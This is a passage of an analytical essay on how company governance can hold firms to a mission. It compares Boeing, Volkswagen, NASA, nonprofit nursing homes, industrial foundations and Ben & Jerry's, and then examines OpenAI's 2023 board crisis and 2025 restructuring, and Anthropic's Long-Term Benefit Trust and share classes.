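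The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA managers gradually came to accept damage to Challenger's seals, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives to save time. Earlier shuttle flights had come back with slightly damaged seals, and each safe return made the damage seem less worrying. Removing the schedule pressure might not have been enough to break that habit.

### Where the warnings stopped

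| | Boeing | Volkswagen | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the people at the top know? | Directors allegedly heard little about MCAS until after the first crash | No evidence that the supervisory board knew before the scandal | Top officials did not hear the objection to Challenger's launch |
| What did they stand to lose? | Billions of dollars for shareholders, and reputations | Billions of euros, and jobs | The shuttle programme, and reputations |
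| Who could have stopped it? | Programme managers, the board or the FAA | Engine managers, or regulators who tested cars on the road | Thiokol's managers or NASA's |

Pressure to ship remains even without investors who want a return. Boeing's managers were competing with Airbus, Volkswagen's were trying to increase sales, and NASA's were trying to keep promises to the politicians who funded the agency. Investors may have made that pressure worse at Boeing, but these cases can't show by how much.

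Bad news did not reach people who were both able and willing to act on it. Some managers who heard the warnings had the power to act and chose not to, so better reporting would have helped only if it had reached someone with different priorities. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight. Engineers on any large project raise many concerns, most of which are not followed by a disaster, and a board that stopped work for every one could not finish the project.

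A company can change what its directors hear without changing its owners. Five days after the second crash, Boeing director Arthur Collins proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. In emails quoted by Zurn, Collins described how Medtronic, a medical device maker, had begun every board meeting by reviewing product quality and safety, before discussing financial results or the share price. Medtronic, like Boeing, was a listed company with outside shareholders.

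## Can a foundation or appointed guardians hold a company to a mission?

Volkswagen and NASA got into trouble without arm's-length investors in control, so taking power away from investors isn't enough. Whoever replaces them needs a reason to use it well. Nonprofit status at least removes one reason to use it badly, because a nonprofit can earn a surplus but can't pay it out to the people who control it. Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic took a riskier approach by raising money from investors and letting mission guardians decide how much profit to give up. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that this can leave both the investors and the mission worse off.

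### Why a ban on payouts might build trust

A family choosing a nursing home for a confused parent can't easily tell how well the staff will treat her. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits exist largely because of this problem, which he called contract failure. Families trust a nonprofit more because its managers can't keep the money they save by providing worse care.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, modeled this argument. In their model, the customer pays before the person running the business decides how good the service will be. In a for-profit business, that person keeps any savings as cash. In a nonprofit, they can take the savings only as perks, such as shorter hours or a better office, which they value less than cash. In both cases, they suffer guilt or lose reputation if the service is bad.

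Suppose a nursing home can save $100,000 a year by sedating its residents instead of hiring enough staff to care for them, and the founder would mind this as much as losing $60,000. If the home is for-profit, sedation leaves the founder $40,000 better off. If it is a nonprofit, the founder can take the savings only as perks. If a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to the founder, the savings are worth only $50,000, so the founder hires the staff. Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that for-profit homes did use more sedatives than nonprofit ones.

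Let c(q) be the cost of providing quality q, b the founder's personal loss from each unit of quality withheld, and d the cash value of a dollar of perks. The for-profit founder raises quality until another unit would cost more than b, so c′(q) = b. The nonprofit founder raises it until d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. Because d is less than 1 and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last, the nonprofit provides higher quality.

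Even a selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit, because families will pay more for care they trust. Suppose proper care costs $1 million a year, and families would pay $1 million to a for-profit home and $1.15 million to a nonprofit. The for-profit founder is $40,000 better off, as before, while the nonprofit founder has a $150,000 surplus, worth $75,000 in perks. But if either home could bring in another $400,000 at no extra cost, the for-profit would be worth $440,000 to its founder and the nonprofit only $275,000. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable businesses are unlikely to be nonprofits. They add that a nonprofit's promise is worthless if the founder can collect the money and then convert the nonprofit into an ordinary company.

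The model has two limits that matter for dangerous technologies. First, a founder who feels no guilt and has no reputation to lose (b = 0) will provide equally bad service with or without the ban. Second, families pay extra to protect their own relatives, but customers have much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers, so a selfish founder has little financial reason to choose nonprofit status to prevent harm to third parties.

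Hansmann's theory has had critics from early on. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure explains why donors prefer nonprofits, but not why customers do. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit companies, and that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating is the wrong test. Health care offers a more direct test of whether nonprofits are more trustworthy.

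### Do nonprofits provide better care?

Nonprofit ownership usually seems to hold nursing homes to their mission. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports a meta-analysis of 82 studies in which nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%) and 9% fewer pressure ulcers (2% to 17%). They also broke fewer regulations and restrained residents less often, but chance could explain those two differences. All the statistically significant results favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three.

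In *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015) used official inspections of all 10,168 homes and found lower quality at for-profit homes in five of six categories. Those homes also charged about 10% less, so lower prices may explain some of the gap.

The evidence on deaths is less consistent. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, an Australian study, found that the risk of death was higher in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones, by 13% in cities and 17% in inner regional areas. Unplanned hospital stays were about equally common in both. Several older American studies found fewer deaths in for-profit homes, but *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* points out weaknesses in them. One followed residents for only six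 months, and another counted only deaths inside the home, although for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

Death rates differ little between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals. *Does Ownership Matter*, a meta-analysis of 14 American studies, found that patients at for-profit hospitals were 2% more likely to die (0.3% to 3.8%). If 500 of every 10,000 patients died at nonprofit hospitals, about 510 would die at for-profit ones. For-profit hospitals were also paid 19% more for their care. But *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients died slightly less often at for-profit hospitals (6.26% against 6.53%), though they were readmitted more often.

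The apparent advantage of nonprofit dialysis centres can depend on the study and on what the researchers account for. A meta-analysis of eight studies found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profit centres, but *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar risks for patients treated between 1998 and 2003. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* found that patients at nonprofit centres went to hospital 5% less often, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each centre's location, how long it had had the same owner and patients' treatment before dialysis.

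Nearly all of this research compares different institutions with different patients, so it is weaker evidence than the studies that followed nursing homes through a change of owner. It roughly fits Hansmann's theory, because nonprofits have the clearest advantage in nursing homes, where many residents can't judge their care or complain about it. But Gupta and colleagues found an 11% rise in deaths at homes owned by private equity compared with other for-profit homes. The kind of investor that owns a home may therefore matter about as much as whether it has investors at all.

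### Foundations that own businesses

A nonprofit can't sell shares in itself, which makes it hard to finance a factory. An industrial foundation gets around this by controlling a company that can sell shares.

| Company | Controlling body | Its share of the capital | Its share of the votes | Public shareholders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | about 28% | about 77% | yes |
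| Carlsberg | Carlsberg Foundation | about 30% | about three-quarters | yes |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a trust | almost none | 93% | no |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, through shares that carry ten times the votes of the publicly traded ones. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J.C. Jacobsen created in 1876, controls Carlsberg in a similar way and spends its dividends largely on science. At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes. A separate trust has almost all the votes and hardly any claim on the profits, and the founder's descendants hold the remaining votes.

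In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and three colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that, among listed Danish companies, foundation-owned ones performed at least as well financially as the rest. Hansmann and Thomsen later found better results where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers, which suggests that a foundation works best when it acts as an owner rather than a second management team.

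Lower debt should make an owner less tempted to gamble with lenders' money, as in Jensen and Meckling's example, and a company that expects to last has more future profits to protect. But founders may be more likely to leave strong companies to foundations, which would make foundations look better than they are. These studies also measure financial performance and survival, not harm to other people. Bosch had no outside investors, yet it supplied engine-control software that Volkswagen and other carmakers used in the diesel scandal. German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 for negligent supervision.

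Novo Nordisk's foundation showed in 2025 how forcefully such an owner can act. The company had lost more than half its stock market value in about a year as Eli Lilly, its American rival, overtook it in weight-loss drugs. In May the company announced that its chief executive would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, began attending board meetings as an observer. In October the foundation demanded a much larger change of directors than the board wanted. The two sides couldn't agree, so the company's chair and all six other independent directors stepped down. The foundation held a majority of the shareholder votes, and in November shareholders elected Sørensen chair of the company.

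The foundation thought the board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market. It had the knowledge and power to replace a board within weeks, which scattered shareholders can seldom do, but it used them for a commercial purpose, to make the company compete harder. There is no reason to assume it would act as quickly over a risk to people outside the company.

### Too little or too much

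Fried and Reiter think the record of companies like Novo Nordisk is weak evidence about how guardians behave when they must sacrifice profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first purpose is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, which it can largely achieve by keeping control. Its other purposes are to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. These all require money from the company, so the foundation wants profits for much the same reason as other shareholders do.

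Fried and Reiter set Hershey, the American chocolate maker, apart for a similar reason. A charitable trust that supports a children's school holds about 80% of Hershey's votes. The trustees must protect the school's income, and they would breach that duty if they appointed directors who gave up profit for other causes. Hershey's directors also owe the usual duties to shareholders, because the company is not a public benefit corporation. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia, the software company Mozilla and Bosch are not part of the comparison because they have no outside investors whom a guardian could hurt.

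At Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, the mission can require something that makes investors much poorer. Most critics expect guardians at such companies to do too little. The company will need more money from investors and help from business partners, it depends on its founders, and its employees may own shares. All of them can push for growth, while the guardians get no reward for resisting. A company can pay executives according to its profits, but nobody has a comparable measure of benefit to humanity.

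Fried and Reiter accept this but add that guardians may do too much. Neither investors nor those the guardians are supposed to protect can remove them, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Guardians might misjudge the situation or pursue causes of their own. Costs to investors wouldn't by themselves prove that the arrangement had failed, since it is meant to sacrifice profit. Fried and Reiter count it as a failure if guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They say this happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back. They think Anthropic has reduced the risk by letting a large enough majority of its stockholders end its guardians' power.

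### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly for social causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. Unilever, a consumer goods company many times its size, bought it in 2000 under an unusual agreement that divided control. Unilever would choose the chief executive and control finances and operations. A separate board would protect the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that threatened that integrity. Nine of the board's 11 members were independent directors. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one.

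For two decades Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. Then Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, took up the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added against the board's wishes that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board publicly disowned that sentence. Israeli law also made the plan difficult, because it doesn't let a company sell in Israel while refusing to supply the settlements.

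More than 30 American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and several told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the securities sold at almost $1 billion and the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20–26 billion. The licensee sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. He could then keep selling in the territories without permission from the directors, who had wanted to end his sales there.

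The board sued Unilever, which agreed in a settlement that December to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by Mittal. The two sides soon disagreed about which groups qualified, and the board sued again in 2024. In December 2025 Unilever completed a spin-off of its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. The new parent imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and in early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

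### How much does the case prove?

The financial losses are the least convincing part of the evidence. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the announcement, as rising ingredient costs cut into its profits. The shares fell again in January 2022 on news of Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business. That bid and the arrival of an activist investor probably explain the chief executive's departure better than the Ben & Jerry's dispute does. Unilever had paid only $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, so the dispute could account for most of a $20 billion fall only if it had done enormous damage to Unilever's other brands. The lawsuits and lost investors were real costs, but nobody has shown how large they were.

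The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission is stronger, although they may have failed because they had too little power. They could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the business and could give it away. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which covered matters such as sustainability and farming and was supposed to be nonpartisan. If so, a narrower mission and a better way to enforce it might have prevented the conflict. (Fried disclosed having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

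In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025), Elise-Aimee van den Hoek views the same history more favourably, finding the independent board "surprisingly resilient" and much more effective than contractual promises at preserving the mission. The board did last 25 years under an owner that often disagreed with it. But van den Hoek wrote before Magnum's new rules forced out the independent directors. Their removal suggests that the protection was less durable than it looked.

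Fried and Reiter found only two companies whose investors had no way to dismiss the guardians, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and both had a crisis. Even if the two had been drawn at random from a large group of such companies, the result would be consistent with a true crisis rate anywhere from about 16% to 100%. Ben & Jerry's avoided open conflict for 21 years, while OpenAI's crisis came four years after it created its for-profit arm.

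A quarrel over ice cream is also little evidence of whether guardians are worth having when a product could cause a catastrophe. In the earlier worked example, a $100 billion company spent $2.3 billion on safety when $4.6 billion would have been best for society. Guardians who made it spend the full amount would cost shareholders about $1.4 billion but cut the total cost of safety and disaster by $6.7 billion. Even if they might instead wreck the company by mistake, destroying all $100 billion of its value and achieving nothing, they would be worth having as long as the chance of that was below about 6%. The figures are invented, but they show that guardians can be worth having even if they occasionally cause disasters for investors, though not if they do so often.

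An outside institution can choose a company's guardians, so that they neither appoint themselves nor face dismissal by investors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, for example, chooses the Carlsberg Foundation's directors. Public officials can also supervise guardians, though they may have aims of their own. In 2002 the trustees of the Hershey trust, which supports a children's school, planned to sell the company so that the school would depend less heavily on chocolate. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might hurt the local community, and the trustees gave up. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including some $850 million that belonged to the trust.

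## What happened when OpenAI's mission met its need for capital?

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors rather than investors supplied the money, including $38 million from Musk. The directors had all the control rights and chose their own successors, so donors couldn't vote them out. By Hansmann's reasoning, this arrangement was trustworthy because the directors couldn't pocket anything they saved by being careless. But according to Fried and Reiter, the directors soon concluded that donations would never pay for what they wanted to build.

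### Profits with a ceiling

In 2019 the directors moved the business and its employees into a new for-profit company, which they continued to control. Investors could receive a share of its profits up to a limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times what they put in, and said it expected to set a lower one for later investors. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $3 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

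A cap like this can make investors more cautious, but only if the possible profits are enormous. Suppose the company can follow a careful plan that is certain to return 50 times the investment, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times and a 90% chance of returning nothing. Without a cap, the gamble returns 100 times the investment on average, so investors who care only about average returns prefer it. If returns are capped at 100 times, the gamble's average falls to 10 times, and they prefer the careful plan. But a gamble with a 60% chance of returning 100 times and a 40% chance of returning nothing averages 60 times with or without the cap, so these investors would still choose it over the careful plan.

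Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. By 2023 it had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the for-profit company, but it had no seat on the board. A holding company owned the rest on behalf of the nonprofit, employees and other investors. The nonprofit's own stake was reportedly about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three campaigners. Like the founder in the earlier example, the nonprofit had little of the equity but all the control, except that it would also receive any profits above the caps.

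Investors gave up a great deal, since the directors who ran the company owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit also made concessions, as its new mission statement no longer mentioned being free from the need for a financial return, and it now relied on Microsoft's money and on employees who owned part of the business.

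### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chair and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three did not work for OpenAI: Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

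The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. They lost because the company could not function without people who were free to leave. Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission".

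On Sunday the board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, along with colleagues from OpenAI. By the end of Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would follow unless Altman came back and the board resigned. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier, and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

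Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because employees could continue much the same work at a company that already had rights to OpenAI's technology. They also had money at stake, because Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Those shares would have been worth far less in a company with no staff. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, or how many signed for the money rather than out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

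On November 22 the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive. All the directors except D'Angelo left, two new ones joined him, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Did investors defeat a safety board?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the reversal as a sign that OpenAI had already drifted from its mission. OpenAI's founders had denied shareholders votes, but Microsoft and a workforce that nobody could replace had power without votes. On this view, the board was the last safeguard against people with a large stake in future profits, and it gave in within a week. Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson, arguing in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves.

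Fried and Reiter put more blame on the directors, who answered to nobody and nearly destroyed a company that other people had funded. They doubt that directors chosen by people with money at risk would have acted this way. They also think Altman's dismissal hurt the cause it was apparently meant to serve, since Altman returned, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati eventually went on to found competitors. According to Gioino, neither of them set up mission guardians at their new company.

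The evidence that the board lacked practical power is very strong, but it is less clear that the dispute was about safety. The press reported that some directors thought Altman was releasing products too quickly, and Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper of hers that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded that the cause was a loss of trust in Altman, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

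A loss of trust can still matter for safety. OpenAI's board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, and directors can't supervise a danger that managers don't tell them about. Former OpenAI directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. Boeing's shareholder-elected directors, by contrast, allegedly erred by accepting their chief executive's assurances after the first 737 MAX crash.

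The claim that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe is also hard to prove. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so the board's defeat may not have been why they left.

The board never pointed employees to a specific danger that would justify risking the company. Staff who rejected an unexplained dismissal might have supported a delay if the board had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous. The crisis is therefore good evidence about whether guardians can remove a popular chief executive without explanation, but much weaker evidence about whether they can stop a release.

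### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge

OpenAI soon needed much more money. In December 2024 it proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects. Fried and Reiter say OpenAI proposed this partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had no power to elect directors, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

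OpenAI could not make this change freely, because it had begun as a charity. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general, began a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the finances. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring went through that October, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court.

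The table compares OpenAI's earlier and later arrangements with the plan it abandoned. It draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | 2019–2025 | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit ran it | The nonprofit would be a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints every director |
| Profit or mission? | Mission first in every decision | Directors would balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
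| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if OpenAI builds it | The nonprofit would govern it | No special right | No special right |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company. Microsoft had 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Only the foundation can appoint replacements.

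Unlike the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety or security questions. The company's charter also protects them from liability to shareholders for following this rule, so an investor who loses money because a model was delayed for safety can't successfully sue them.

A committee of the foundation's board can enforce this by demanding that OpenAI make a model safer or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. That condition appears in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information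 its directors get.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds some outside supervision. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the foundation's directors must be available to meet it twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a new mission or a sale of control. The agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it.

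These conditions partly address Fried and Reiter's complaint that guardians have no principals. Investors still can't replace the foundation's directors, but an attorney general can sue the directors for neglecting the mission. Attorneys general have other priorities, though, and depend largely on OpenAI for information.

### Is the foundation's control real?

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit had only "illusory" control because it had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal counts against this claim, though its reversal arguably supports it.

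Not For Private Gain takes a more favourable view, calling the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. Its main objection is that the foundation and the company share most of their directors. In October 2025 Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the company, and the attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second. The other directors owe duties to both the foundation's mission and a company that must usually weigh its shareholders' profits. If they think mostly as company directors, the foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors is a weak check, because they would have to dismiss themselves. The agreement with California requires them to take annual training on the difference between the two duties.

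OpenAI's mission automatically takes priority only on safety and security issues. It doesn't when OpenAI decides how to lobby governments, for example, although lobbying could affect how strictly the law treats every AI company. The attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include anything the safety committee decides, which gives the committee some room to extend its reach. But a September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published apparently contains the full description of the committee's powers. The committee's members are also part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees, so they can't do much without staff of their own.

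In its published principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it instead, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general required the new company to adopt these principles. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

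The foundation's larger stake also means that caution could cost it more. If delaying a model took $1 billion off OpenAI's value, the foundation would lose about $260 million, compared with about $20 million under its old 2% stake. It would also lose more in an accident, and the old structure had already promised it all the profits above the caps. But the foundation is now more like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which needs its company's profits to pay for its charitable work.

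The foundation gets additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The incentive would probably be strongest if the price were near the target as the deadline approached, when a short delay could cost the foundation all of the additional shares.

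OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Critics objected, but Fried told Gioino that the change would make little difference, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety. The company's charter says only that the company "may" support safe development. The binding protection is the rule about safety decisions, and keeping "safely" in the mission statement without that rule would have protected less.

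### Has the safety committee stopped anything?

The foundation is not publicly known to have used its power to halt a release, but that is only weak evidence that it never has. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever blocked a model or demanded changes, because its discussions are confidential. OpenAI's annual report on its mission doesn't have to list the committee's decisions either.

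A committee can influence managers without a formal veto, because managers who expect it to reject a model may fix the problem before asking for approval. But a committee that approves everything would also show no public vetoes. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to record the reasons for its decisions when it makes them, which would at least let an outside official tell these two cases apart. OpenAI's agents have since caused several serious incidents, and nothing public shows what the committee did about them.

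Stopping one release would be a smaller step than dismissing Altman. The committee could point to test results, and employees would keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares. Investors and employees could still apply the pressure that worked in 2023. Fried argues that the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the old board. He doesn't expect the current directors, whom he says Altman selected, to do anything drastic, but their successors might.

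### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and decided unanimously that he had sued too late.

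Musk had three years to sue. Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the case. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said substantial evidence supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

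The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026). It also never reached the allegation that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk planned to appeal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026).

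The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's new structure but did not show that the structure was right. It also illustrates how hard it can be for anyone but a public official to hold a charity to its purpose. Musk was a founder of OpenAI and one of its biggest early donors, and he could pay for years of litigation, yet he failed to get a ruling on his main complaint. Most of the people OpenAI is meant to benefit have no realistic way to sue, so enforcement depends mostly on the attorneys general.

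### A share listing on hold

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering. Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said it might delay the offering because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

In September, Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given what the company needed to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so it could make decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders.

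Safety may be a sincere reason for the delay, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons. The *New York Times* reported in June that OpenAI was hesitating because shares of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had jumped and then fallen sharply after its own listing. In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December 1 it had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The listing may now come in the first half of 2027.

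Under the present rules, people who bought OpenAI shares in a listing could not appoint directors. They would join the shareholders who can remove up to a third of the board each year, and they could sell if they thought the foundation was too cautious. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure depressed the share price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. The foundation could also weaken its own position, because its control depends on a special class of stock that the agreement with California leaves its directors free to give up.

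## Can Anthropic's trust protect safety from public shareholders?

OpenAI postponed its IPO, but Anthropic went ahead with one. On November 19, 2026, investors paid about $81 billion for 980 million Anthropic shares, at $83 each, in the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares gave them a claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no power over the company. Anthropic warned in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, as Lichtenberg reports.

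Anthropic had prepared for this since 2023, when it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company expected to face decisions with consequences far beyond its own business, and wanted its directors to have a reason to weigh the public's interests against stockholders' in those decisions. It therefore let disinterested trustees choose most of the directors.

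### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A trades on the stock exchange.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
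| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | None | A single share that elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Of the five classes, Class E has the vaguest voting rights. Anthropic says on the S-1's cover only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters", and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these "specified protections". These votes don't give employees a seat on the board, because the trust and the founders can together elect every director. Employees also lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

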